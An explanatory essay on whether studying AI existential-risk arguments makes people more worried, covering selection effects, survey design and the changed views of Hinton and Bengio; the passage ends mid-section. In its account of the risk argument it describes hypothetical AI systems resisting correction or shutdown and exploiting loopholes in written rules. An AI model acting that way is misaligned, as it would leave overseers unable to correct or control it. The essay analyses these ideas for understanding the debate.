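# Whether careful thought about AI risk changes people's views, and how expert and non-expert estimates compare

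## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. Informed people disagree enormously about how likely this is. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Many people who worry about AI risk say that they became worried by thinking the arguments through, and that most others who did the same would become worried too.

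Seth Herd, who works full time on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), made the claim in an August 2025 comment on William MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025). He wrote, "The more people think seriously about this question, the more pessimistic they are." Herd added that people who work on the problem reach different estimates, but almost all put the chance of disaster far above 10%. A commenter called Arepo replied the next day, "Citation needed on this point." Arepo wrote that nobody knows how many people have studied the arguments and rejected them, because such people have much less reason to publicise their views. Herd conceded that he had no clean citation and doubted that one existed. He based the claim on many individual opinions and several surveys, and said he would be very happy to learn that he was wrong.

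Herd's sentence has at least three meanings, and people on both sides slide between them.

The most modest version of the claim is a correlation: people who have thought more about AI risk are, on average, more worried than people who have thought less. Testing it requires a survey that records each person's level of worry and their engagement, meaning the time they have spent reading, discussing or thinking through the arguments for and against. The sample also has to include people who studied the arguments and then stopped following the topic, who are the hardest to find.

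The stronger, causal claim is that thinking about AI risk makes a person more worried than they would otherwise have been. The effect of engagement is the change that engagement itself produces. Comparing different people at a single point in time can't isolate this effect. Researchers need to follow the same people over time and find some way to tell what they would have believed without that engagement.

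The claim has force in an argument, though, because it implies that the worry is better founded than the calm it replaced. Herd clearly meant this too, since he called time on task the most important factor for success in any endeavour and concluded that people who have spent that time on alignment deserve far more weight. A track record would be the natural evidence, but nobody can have one on human extinction. Researchers can instead check whether people who engage with AI risk get better at predicting nearer events in AI, whether they can state the opposing case in terms its holders accept, and whether people who start far apart and read the same balanced material end up closer together. None of these tests would settle the matter alone, because people can converge on a mistake, for example.

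The correlation could hold even if engaging with AI risk never changed anyone's mind. People who already found the idea frightening would still read more about it and take more of the jobs in the field, and people who found it silly would soon stop reading. A survey would then find well-read people more worried than others purely because of who had kept reading.

Selection can also hide a real effect. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he avoided the subject for years because he feared the arguments might convince him and leave him with moral duties he didn't want. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody could read it without becoming a vegetarian. Gowers is one case, and he has since started reading about AI risk. But if many persuadable people avoid the arguments as he did, those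 who engage with them are harder to persuade than average, and studying them will understate how much the arguments could change people's views.

If engaging with AI risk changes people's views, that also doesn't show that their new views are accurate. A juror who hears only the prosecution will probably grow surer that the defendant is guilty, whether or not that is true.

### The argument and the main replies

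The argument that people are supposed to think through begins with AI's capabilities. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, a short post meant to state the case with as few assumptions as possible, starts from the premise that artificial superintelligence is a matter of time, because nothing in principle prevents it and nobody should count on politics to stop it.

Developers shape such systems through training rather than writing their goals by hand, so a system may end up with goals its makers did not want. The next step is instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. More computers and money would help a system pursue whatever goal it has, and being switched off would stop it. It would therefore have a reason to resist correction, and if it planned better than its makers did, they might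 not get another chance to correct it. Companies can shut off a misbehaving system today, as Broad and Metz (2026) note in *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, but some experts worry that future systems will resist. People who accept these steps differ widely in how confident they are in them. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like present methods, would be "a death sentence". Others think only that the stakes and the uncertainty are great enough to call for caution and research.

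Critics have a reply to nearly every step of the argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker objects that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. Any intelligent system, he argues, is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The blogger Scott Alexander replies in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that the argument needs nothing subtler. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026) is the latest long reply in this exchange. Other critics expect AI systems to remain tools without drives of their own, or expect people always to be able to turn them off. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin suggested to Soares at a public event that large language models, having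 learned from human writing, may be better able to interpret human goals and values than earlier kinds of AI were. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes the event. Oren Etzioni, founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Broad and Metz in September 2026 that "we are very far away" from such dangers and that an escaped virus worried him more. Arepo objects that the argument depends on many premises and fails if any one of them is false. These include that intelligence does little to steer an agent towards decent goals, that developers end up with a hostile system despite working at every stage to make it do what they want, and that nobody notices in time to stop it. Arepo weakly believes most of the premises but still has very little concern about extinction.

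Gowers sorts exchanges about AI risk into layers. The first layer is the objections that immediately come to mind, the second is the common replies to them, and the third is the replies to those. Gowers says that until recently his own objections came almost entirely from the first layer. His main one in January 2025 was that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anybody. These layers make it harder to measure engagement in hours, because two people can spend the same amount of time on the subject and reach different layers. Forming a considered view can also take a long time. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought about the risk from superintelligence, and needed several months.

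### What a risk estimate is

A risk estimate, popularly called p(doom), is the probability a person assigns to an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The wording of the question can change the answer a good deal. Gowers counts only extinction, while MacAskill counts anything that soon locks in a future of almost no value, including an AI takeover that leaves people alive. Kestin and Soares asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who expects governments to step in might answer 5% without that assumption and 40% with it, without having changed their mind about anything.

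Even a well-worded question produces one number that mixes likelihood with ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. You might reasonably estimate the probability of rolling a star as 1/3, the share of stars among the faces you have seen. But you know of only one star among the six faces, so your confidence in a star should be 1/6. The three hidden faces could all have stars, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6.

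Lohn proposes that experts split their judgement into certainty that catastrophe will happen, certainty that it will not, and ignorance, with the three adding up to one. The risk estimate is then the certainty of catastrophe divided by the total certainty. An estimate of 25% could come from 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which describes a person with no ignorance, or from 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, which describes a person who knows almost nothing. So someone could learn a great deal by engaging with AI risk without changing their estimate.

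*AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors reposted in 2026, goes further. It argues that no validated model supports these numbers, because analysts have no set of similar past events to count and no theory from which to derive a figure. This is a serious objection to using the numbers to measure the danger. It is a weaker objection to using them as a record of what people believe, which is all that the correlation claim and the causal claim require.

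How much people worry about AI can also differ from how likely they think a catastrophe is. *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* points out that when philosophers confidently dismiss AI risk, it is often unclear whether they think the risk is negligible or think that people should ignore it anyway. One commenter on that piece argues for ignoring it because companies, universities and governments already take the problem seriously, and because nobody can do useful research on a technology that does not exist yet. Conversely, Arepo's impression is that several AI safety organisations work hard on practical problems without thinking extinction very likely. A study that finds people "more concerned" therefore has to specify whether their worry or their risk estimates changed.

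### Who counts as an expert

Much of the evidence compares four groups. AI researchers publish or work in artificial intelligence or machine learning, whether or not they have studied AI's risks. Safety specialists study or try to reduce the risks from advanced AI for a living, and many are also AI researchers. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on world events within about two years. The public is everybody else. Pollsters try to reach the public with samples that resemble a country's adults or voters, so the audience at a lecture on AI extinction doesn't count as one.

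AI researchers, safety specialists and superforecasters can all be called experts, but for different reasons. Field counted anyone as an AI expert who had completed graduate-level coursework in machine learning or had a year of professional experience in it, which grouped academics, engineers and safety specialists together. Kestin and Soares counted audience members as experts if they ticked "Expert level" when asked how much they had heard or read about the arguments. A skilled engineer who has never come across instrumental convergence could easily meet the first definition but not the second, while a philosopher who has written about it for years but never trained a model could meet only the second. Superforecasters may have neither trained a model nor written about the arguments, and are considered experts because of how often they have been right about other things.

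Knowledge of AI may not be the most relevant kind. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* credits Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, with observing that most insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields in which they imagine it starting. For instance, a virologist may be better placed than a programmer to judge the risk of an engineered pandemic. An outsider can usually trust a consensus of experts, as Hanania remarks in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, but here there is no consensus, so the outsider first has to choose which experts to trust.

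### Selection, before-and-after studies and experiments

A selection effect is a difference between groups that comes from who enters, stays in or is counted in each group, rather than from what happens to them there. For example, the members of a running club are fitter than their neighbours. Running surely helps, but fit people are also more likely to join, people who hate running quit, and a count taken at a club run misses the members who didn't attend. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, extends the idea to arguments, since people may discover and pass on some arguments more readily than others. A newcomer who reads everything they can find could therefore still be reading an unrepresentative sample.

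In a before-and-after study, researchers ask the same people the same question before and after an event. Suppose you rate your cold on Monday, drink honey and lemon all week, and rate it again on Sunday. You will probably feel better, but you won't know whether the drink helped, because colds pass anyway. Kestin and Soares used this design at Harvard in March 2026. They polled the audience, Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Kestin questioned him for about 35 and raised counterarguments, the audience asked questions, and then everyone had the chance to answer the poll again. Because each listener is compared only with themselves, lasting differences between listeners can't be mistaken for change. But there was no comparison audience that heard a different talk, the listeners could guess which answer Soares would prefer, and all of them had chosen to come. Soares also co-wrote the study.

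A randomised experiment assigns treatments by chance. Suppose a gardener with forty tomato plants tosses a coin for each and feeds only those that come up heads. Sun, soil and other influences will probably be about equal across the two groups, so the feed is the most likely explanation for any large difference in the crop. Field used survey software to assign each participant one of four readings at random: a summary of alignment fears by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general by Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a *WIRED* article about AI misuse that mentioned neither existential risk nor human-level AI and served as the baseline. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading.

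Such an experiment can test the causal claim, but only for the texts the researcher picked and the few minutes participants spent on them. Randomly assigning people to months of thought is much harder, because they have to agree to the work and keep at it. If the bored or unconvinced drop out, the results are again subject to selection bias.

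## The view that careful thought leads to concern

People who hold this view think that most of those who dismiss AI risk have not yet thought about it properly. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist and textbook author, said so in his 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. *The Economist* had ended its review of *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the risk, by saying that the subject deserved "hard thinking". Russell asked whether the great minds of the day were already doing it, and answered, "Not yet, as far as I am aware." He complained that a great deal of effort had instead gone into "various forms of denial".

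Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun for their work on deep learning, told the journalist Garrison Lovely much the same in autumn 2023. He said most machine learning researchers still felt uneasy about the question, partly because "you really have to read about the topic to start understanding risks". Five or ten years earlier, he said, he might have answered that people would simply build smarter machines to do what they want. The interview is Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*.

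Neither man said how much reading is needed. *The title is reasonable* comes closer to giving an amount. It defends *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of the danger. It tells the book's critics, "I don't believe you that you actually disagree" with the core thesis, provided they pay attention to what the book says. By that standard, the reading needed is one book, which takes several hours to read attentively.

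### Why a first reaction may mislead

If people mostly reject AI risk because of how it sounds, their rejection is poor evidence about the risk. Russell gave the charity evaluator GiveWell several reasons why AI researchers had dismissed or overlooked it in *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). For years the idea had been associated with science fiction and with a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked strong technical credentials. Researchers believed strongly in AI's benefits, and some took talk of danger as a technophobic attack on their field. Most had projects that promised results sooner, and nobody had a framework for studying the question rigorously. In the late 1990s Russell ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most of his colleagues weren't interested in the long-term effects of major advances in AI. None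 of these reasons is an objection to the argument for AI risk. They suggest that the field was silent for so long mostly because researchers hadn't paid attention to the question, so the silence isn't good evidence that they had considered the risk and rejected it.

The arguments themselves are also strange. Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Soares, begins *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* by observing that human brains can do astrophysics even though evolution never selected them for it. He infers that one general ability underlies all the sciences, and that a machine with that ability would vastly outperform people at once or very soon afterwards. A newcomer has little everyday experience to check this against and will probably compare it with films.

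Bengio describes a more personal obstacle in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023). Researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, so they find it painful to consider that the work may be greatly destructive, and they brush the thought aside or settle for a reassuring argument. Speaking up can also mean leaving a job. Hinton resigned from a senior position at Google specifically to share his concerns, according to Fortune (2023).

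That pressure has probably eased since. By 2024 Bengio thought that people no longer systematically ridiculed talk of extreme risks. Also, anyone can explain an opponent's belief by a motive. Russell suspects that tribalism led a group of AI researchers to declare that superhuman robots are probably impossible. Yet when Etzioni attributes the warnings of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking to fear of the unknown, Russell calls it a "classic ad hominem argument". Russell is right about Etzioni, but his own remark about tribalism is also ad hominem. Bengio is more careful and says that cognitive biases are most likely at work in his own thinking too.

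### Dismissals with short answers

Russell's better evidence is the dozens of dismissals he had read or heard. One was that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Perhaps the most common response among AI researchers was that people can always switch the machine off. Russell answers with instrumental convergence, and adds that a superintelligent machine would have foreseen the switch and taken steps against it.

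Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, shares Pinker's view that intelligence is not a single quantity, and concluded that "smarter than humans" means nothing. Russell points out that chimpanzees probably beat humans at some short-term memory tasks, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe had made a similar complaint about Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Etzioni had polled experts, found that most of them expected superintelligence to be more than 25 years away, and concluded that it was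 no threat. That conclusion doesn't follow, because superintelligence could still be catastrophic if it arrives after 25 years.

I think these replies succeed against the dismissals they address, but they support the larger view less than they seem to. Russell chose which dismissals to answer, and a researcher may have better reasons than the quip they gave at a conference. Refuting a bad objection also doesn't supply a reason to expect disaster. The reply about the off switch assumes that the machine pursues an objective and plans ahead, which critics who expect AI to remain a tool deny.

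Russell's conclusion is modest as well. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020), which reviews the book he adapted the article from, quotes him as saying he had "yet to see" a reasonable objection. The reviewer adds that Russell defends a much weaker claim than Bostrom's, roughly that AI will at some point become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that maybe we should worry about this. Russell's chapter on the debate closes with a joke that sceptics and believers both want a couple of bright people to start on the problem and neither want to panic. A reader could accept everything in that chapter and still hold a much milder view than Soares's "death sentence".

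Bengio's *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) replies to a longer list of objections, from thirteen groups of people. Some replies are as short as Russell's. To people who say that AI systems merely predict the next word, he answers that what matters is what a system can achieve, whatever its method. Other replies need a longer argument. In one, a company gives an AI a main goal and a written list of things it must not do. If the goal is easy to reach within the rules, there is no problem. If it is hard, the AI has to search for a way to satisfy both, and it is likely to find readings of the rules that follow their wording but defeat their purpose, as corporate lawyers do with tax law. Bengio thinks that nobody can write the rules completely enough to prevent this.

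He found that many arguments for not worrying were "intuitions of people who feel certain that there is no danger", without convincing reasoning behind them. Herd similarly complained that people who argue for a low risk estimate rarely address the strongest points of the opposing arguments.

Whether careful thought leads to concern depends a good deal on who bears the burden of proof. Bengio holds that with stakes this high, people should have very strong evidence before they conclude that there is nothing to worry about. By that standard, even a 5% chance of catastrophe is cause for concern, as Bengio himself says. Someone who thinks the burden falls on those predicting an unprecedented disaster could follow all of his reasoning and remain unconcerned. More reading may not settle this disagreement, because it is about how to act under uncertainty. Ignorance of the arguments also doesn't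 always plausibly explain why people disagree. LeCun, for example, has debated Bengio many times and still disagrees with him.

### Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind

The two most famous converts seem at first to fit the view well. Hinton did much to develop deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, and in May 2023 he warned that the technology could wipe out humanity. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months.

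But Hinton had known the central argument for years. In The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), the reporter asks him at a conference whether people could control an AI. Hinton compares this to asking whether a child can control his parents. He allows that babies can control their mothers because of biological hardwiring, but says that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. In the same conversation he tells Bostrom that he expects AI "no sooner than 2070". Bostrom asks why Hinton does the research when he expects governments to use it to terrorise people, and Hinton replies that the prospect of discovery is "too sweet".

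Geoffrey Hinton's change of mind in 2023 was mainly about how intelligent AI would become. He had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, MIT Sloan reported, but that year he said he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. Fortune (2024) traces his alarm to a chatbot that correctly explained why a joke he had made up was funny.

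Hinton's surprise came with some new reasoning. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2023), he calls himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks" and explains what moved him. Ten thousand copies of one neural network can each study different data, and when one copy learns something, it can share the changes in connection strengths with the rest. People can't do this because each brain is wired differently. This argument mattered to him, but it concerns how capable digital minds could become. He already believed that smarter things are hard to control, and that belief had not stopped him from working on AI when the danger seemed half a century or more away.

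### Yoshua Bengio's change of mind

Bengio's case is closer to a test, because he read a full statement of the argument at a known time. He could already have heard it from David Krueger, whose master's degree he supervised and who worried about AI risk throughout, but Bengio says he "didn't really pay too much attention". He then read and evaluated a draft of Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*. He understood the argument intellectually and became more aware of the risk, but human-level AI seemed decades to centuries away. He still believed that AI research was, on balance, on a good course, and he continued his work.

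When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, though, he was increasingly impressed, and GPT-4 then showed clear progress on the deliberate reasoning he had thought was missing. He cut his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. His concern grew over that winter and spring, and he signed an open letter asking for more caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. He also began to read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody yet knows how to make an AI agent controllable, a conclusion he calls critically important.

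The new systems changed Bengio's view a great deal, after his first reading had done little by itself. The later reading seems to have done more than the first, but he was already worried by then, so his experience can't show what the same reading would do to a calm person. In the interview with Obsolete he gives the book somewhat more credit, saying that it had begun to dawn on him in 2019 that the problem was not easy, and that when his forecast changed it was a matter of "one plus one equals two". Perhaps the argument worried him only once he had a reason to think it urgent, in which case it was a real cause of his concern but not enough on its own. Both accounts are recollections from after the change, and people tend to remember their opinions as having developed more neatly than they did. The evidence about Hinton's earlier view is firmer in this respect, because a reporter wrote it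 down in 2015.

### What converts can show

Hinton and Bengio show that deeply informed people, not only outsiders, can come to fear AI, even when the fear casts doubt on their life's work. Bengio told TIME that the two reached very similar conclusions "without talking to each other", which makes it less likely that one persuaded the other. But both were reacting to the same kind of AI system within months of each other, so their conclusions are not independent evidence.

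A list of people who became concerned about AI risk can't show how often thinking about it produces concern, because the list leaves out those who were unconvinced. Suppose forty well-known researchers announce that they studied the arguments and became alarmed. They would be 80% of those who studied the arguments if there were fifty in total, but only 1% if there were four thousand. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* points out that many unconvinced people stop partway through the arguments. Two of the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award became alarmed, while LeCun did not. This group has a known size, but three people are far too few to estimate a rate, and the comparison became interesting only after two of them had changed their minds.

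If careful thought leads to concern, people randomly assigned to study the arguments about AI risk should end up more worried than people assigned to study something else. A study could, for example, randomly assign half of 400 volunteers to spend twenty hours on the best material on both sides, and the other half to spend twenty hours on earthquakes. If a startling new AI system came out halfway through, both groups would hear about it, so its influence wouldn't be confused with that of the reading. Nobody can separate those influences for Hinton or Bengio. The researchers would have to keep volunteers who dropped out in their assigned groups when comparing the results.

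The view's defenders would also have to say beforehand what counts as careful thought. Otherwise they can dismiss every calm reader as not having thought hard enough, and no result could count against them. Arepo made this complaint to Herd, noting that one can always tell the unconvinced that they read the wrong arguments. The researchers should also ask all 400 volunteers at the start when they expect human-level AI. If Hinton and Bengio are typical, the reading will most affect those who expect it soon and have rather little effect on those who think it is a century away.

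## The view that selection explains the pattern

A critic can accept that Hinton and Bengio changed their minds honestly and still doubt that careful thought usually leads to concern. Some critics think selection is so strong that agreement among well-read people is poor evidence that the arguments are good. Few go further and claim that the arguments never persuade anyone.

Sempere, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety, made this case in 2023. He was uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of catastrophe by 2070, and had recently met someone who put it at 96%. His own estimate was around 10%, so he still thought the risk important but objected to near-certainty. He warned readers that he was arguing largely against views he had absorbed between 2016 and 2019, which perhaps nobody still held. He also worried that by putting a gut feeling into words he might only be rationalising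 it.

### Sempere's reasons for doubt

Sempere observes that a small and intelligent community has put a lot of time into arguments that advanced AI is dangerous, and that no community has put the same effort into arguments that it isn't. He quotes a fellow forecaster who compares this to Christian apologetics. Many more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so a fair-minded newcomer will find the defenders better prepared, whether or not God exists. Sempere adds that he needed a while to understand what Thomas Aquinas's five proofs of God's existence claim and why they fail. If a newcomer can't refute an argument on first hearing, that is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

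The forecaster also describes how the best objections to the case for AI risk might never appear. Someone who hears the case and thinks the chance can't exceed one in a million will probably work on something else. If asked why, they may give weak reasons that AI safety researchers can easily rebut. They might have a much stronger argument after years of work, but hardly anyone spends years attacking an idea they find silly. This is more troubling when the people who move on know something relevant, such as neuroscientists who doubt that bigger networks will produce the abilities in question, or engineers who find progress slow.

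Believers also tend to meet sceptics one at a time. Sempere has heard keen advocates say that every newcomer rejects the argument for a personal reason, and that they can persuade each one by discussing it. But if ten sceptics have ten different objections, an advocate can answer one in each conversation and never face all ten together. Sempere would rather collect all the evidence on both sides and weigh it at once.

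Some of Sempere's unease is about the community. People who move to the San Francisco Bay Area often raise their estimates, and he suspects that they are partly responding to local leaders who treat high estimates as the rational ones. He had taken part in ESPR, a rationality camp for young people, and came to think that taking people out of their normal lives makes them more receptive to strange ideas, true or false. The Center for Applied Rationality ran the camp until 2019, and he quotes one of the center's co-founders, who wrote after leaving that its workshops had a usually hidden aim of luring people into fear of AI. A camp instructor replied that the camp had since separated from the center and had been trying to reduce such problems. Sempere treats the experience as a reason to adjust his own view and doesn't necessarily expect it to generalise.

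He also distrusts long chains of reasoning built from loose concepts. Many of the early arguments he absorbed seemed to be about something like AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent, or a vastly improved Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb. Today's systems come from deep learning, and Sempere isn't sure which of the old worries still apply. He accepts that an arbitrarily powerful intelligence would endanger humanity. But that claim covers only the extreme case, and the same dangers may appear earlier in milder forms. Human-level AI might also be only about as transformative as the industrial revolution.

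He draws a comparison with the land value tax. Many people have been persuaded that this tax should not distort anyone's decisions because the supply of land is fixed, but having to measure the value of the land itself can reintroduce inefficiency. An argument with several such steps can become much weaker. Someone who gives each of six steps an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only 26%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke AI risk into steps like this, and the method tends to produce lower estimates. Soares replied that the method is biased. Sempere felt social pressure to accept that reply outright, but he wanted to give some weight to both possibilities.

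### Replies to Sempere and to a similar argument

The forecaster who brought up apologetics conceded that the comparison has limits. Defenders of evolution also compiled many answers to creationists, and they were right. New scientific theories that later win acceptance also have few informed critics at first. So a one-sided supply of arguments undercuts the inference from "we have studied the merits, and they clearly favour us" to "we are right", but it doesn't show that the view is false.

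The forecasters also discussed Ben Garfinkel and Rohin Shah, two researchers who count as sceptics within the field. Their example suggests that informed critics stay in the discussion and speak up. One forecaster replied that both still think AI is a very big deal. If they are the most sceptical people in the discussion, most of those who think the danger is negligible have already left it.

Philip Trammell makes a related argument in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, and the commenter Raemon replied to it more directly in a LessWrong discussion in September 2025. Raemon had held back for a while, suspecting that clever arguments for AI risk might convince people without being true. Over four years Raemon read the critics, including the economist Robin Hanson, and concluded that "they didn't seem to even understand or address the main points". Raemon added that some critics have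 since dealt with most of those points, but that their counterarguments mainly affect what people should do about the risk and don't make it small. Noosphere89, who had posted the essay, agreed that bad objections are some evidence for the arguments, but said selection is so strong and so hard to remove that comparing arguments can give anyone only limited evidence.

Raemon's approach is better than counting how many people hold each view, because it tests the arguments against real replies. But the people who publish replies are also a selected group, and the most capable critics may not have bothered to write one.

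### How a gap can arise without persuasion

A little algebra separates the two explanations. Call the average risk estimate of people who have engaged with the arguments A, and the average among people who haven't C. Let B be what the engaged people would have averaged if they had never engaged. Then:

A − C = (A − B) + (B − C)

The observed gap equals the effect of engagement on those who engaged plus the gap that would have existed anyway. The equation always holds because B cancels out. But a survey measures only A and C, and nobody can observe B directly.

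In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 100 start with a risk estimate of 20% and 900 start at 1%. Half of the worried people and 5% of the sceptics engage with the arguments, and nobody ever changes their estimate.

| Group | People at 20% | People at 1% | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 900 | 2.9% |
| Engaged | 50 | 45 | 11.0% |
| Not engaged | 50 | 855 | 2.0% |
| Still engaged after 30 sceptics drop out | 50 | 15 | 15.6% |

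In a survey, engaged people would give estimates more than five times as high as everyone else's. If 30 of the 45 engaged sceptics then lose interest, the engaged group's average estimate rises from 11.0% to 15.6%. Someone who surveyed the group before and after those sceptics left, without tracking individuals, might conclude that longer study makes people more worried.

Selection and persuasion can also occur together. If engagement had raised every engaged person's estimate by three points, the gap would have been about 12 points, of which 9 came from selection. Selection can also hide persuasion. If worried people avoid the subject, those who engage with it might average 3% before reading anything, while the others average 6%. A three-point effect would then leave both groups at 6%, and the survey would show no gap.

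The equation helps sort Sempere's complaints. If people raise their estimates after moving to the Bay Area because their new friends expect it, they have changed their minds, so the change is part of the effect of engagement. But social pressure gives no reason to trust their new estimates. The term A − B also covers only people who chose to engage, whereas Herd's claim was about people in general. Those who never read about AI risk might respond quite differently if someone persuaded them to read about it.

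### From first article to recognised expert

Selection begins with who reads or hears about AI risk. Friends, temperament and a taste for strange ideas affect whether a person opens an article about human extinction, and everyone in Kestin and Soares's Harvard audience had chosen to attend.

Trammell's essay is mainly about who keeps listening to the arguments. In his model, each person judges how compelling a round of arguments is, with their own random error. People who find a round compelling enough stay for the next, and the others leave. For example, a case might have five steps, each of which 80% of listeners accept regardless of their view of the others. Of 1,000 people who hear the first step, 800 stay for the second, 640 for the third, 512 for the fourth and 410 for the fifth, and 328 accept the conclusion. Four in five of the 410 who heard the whole case believe it, but if all 1,000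 had heard every step, about two thirds would have rejected at least one.

The believers have a further reason to feel secure. Each sceptic left over a step that 80% of people accept, so each sceptic's objection looks eccentric, even though sceptics outnumber believers two to one. The model doesn't require anyone to be biased or dishonest, and it allows the arguments to change people's minds. The mistake is to treat the four in five as the share of all people the arguments would persuade.

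In the discussion of *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, the writer 1a3orn compared this selection effect to emails promising a Nigerian fortune. An implausible opening puts off suspicious readers early, so the scammer wastes no time on them. A movement with a weak early step in its argument, or an abrasive leader, could face few objections to its later claims because the people likely to object have already left. Noosphere89 answered that the filter works even when everyone is trying to find the truth. The commenter Charlie Steiner thought that people probably engage with all the arguments at different rates and lose patience with the subject as a whole, but that this makes little difference to the result.

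Taking a job in AI safety is a much stronger filter, since few people would devote their career to a problem they consider imaginary. A specialist who works on AI risk for 2,000 hours a year then spends as much time on it as 400 curious people who spend five hours each. Nearly all the hours of thought about AI risk therefore come from people who found the case convincing before they had put in most of those hours.

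Surveys add another selection effect, because people who think a question is silly may not answer it. Published estimates leave out even more people. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible has little reason to work out whether it is 0.1% or 0.001%, and someone who thinks such numbers are meaningless won't give one.

A natural rule for deciding whose estimates to take seriously is to listen to people who have shown that they can reason carefully about strange futures. But people who think such futures are unlikely, or impossible to influence, will rarely spend the time needed to demonstrate that ability, just as an astronomer who thinks astrology is baseless won't spend years studying horoscopes. The rule is still sensible in most fields, because it excludes people who know nothing about the subject. In AI risk, it probably also makes the average estimate among recognised experts higher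 than that of equally able and well-informed people who had no prior interest in the subject.

Money affects which arguments people hear. AI safety organisations pay people to develop and explain their case, while many detailed critics write on personal blogs. The pseudonymous blogger segyges has compiled a reading list of such critics, which includes the whole blog of the AI researcher Beren Millidge and an essay by 1a3orn on why arguments for AI doom seem undefeatable. The list is evidence that serious criticism exists, though a newcomer is less likely to find it than a bestselling book. Critics of the prevailing ideas about superintelligence are now building institutions too. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL, which will study how fast AI advances and what slows its effects on society.

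### Selection among people who build AI

Among AI developers, selection may work in the opposite direction. A graduate who expects advanced AI to kill everyone has a reason not to help build it. Suppose 200 machine learning graduates consider jobs at AI companies, and 50 of them put the risk at 30% while the other 150 put it at 2%. Their average estimate is 9%. If 40 of the worried graduates choose other work, the 160 who become developers average 3.75%. An observer could mistakenly conclude that hands-on experience with AI makes people less worried. Departures have the same effect. For example, a survey of Google's researchers after Hinton resigned would not include him.

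Developers also have salaries, shares and reputations at stake, and may persuade themselves that the risk is low. This pressure can lower the estimates of people already in the job, even if nobody joins or leaves because of the risk. Safety specialists have a financial interest too, since their jobs depend on other people taking the risk seriously, but developers probably have much more money to lose.

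Some worried people join AI companies to make the systems safer rather than staying away. Sempere would like to know what people conclude simply from working with the most advanced models. He thinks their independent impressions are hard but not impossible to isolate, because the safety community may already have influenced them. Nobody knows whether these pressures together raise or lower the average risk estimate among developers.

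### People who were not persuaded, or changed back

Some people have thought about AI risk for a long time without accepting the usual conclusion. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They reject both utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI almost as a separate species.

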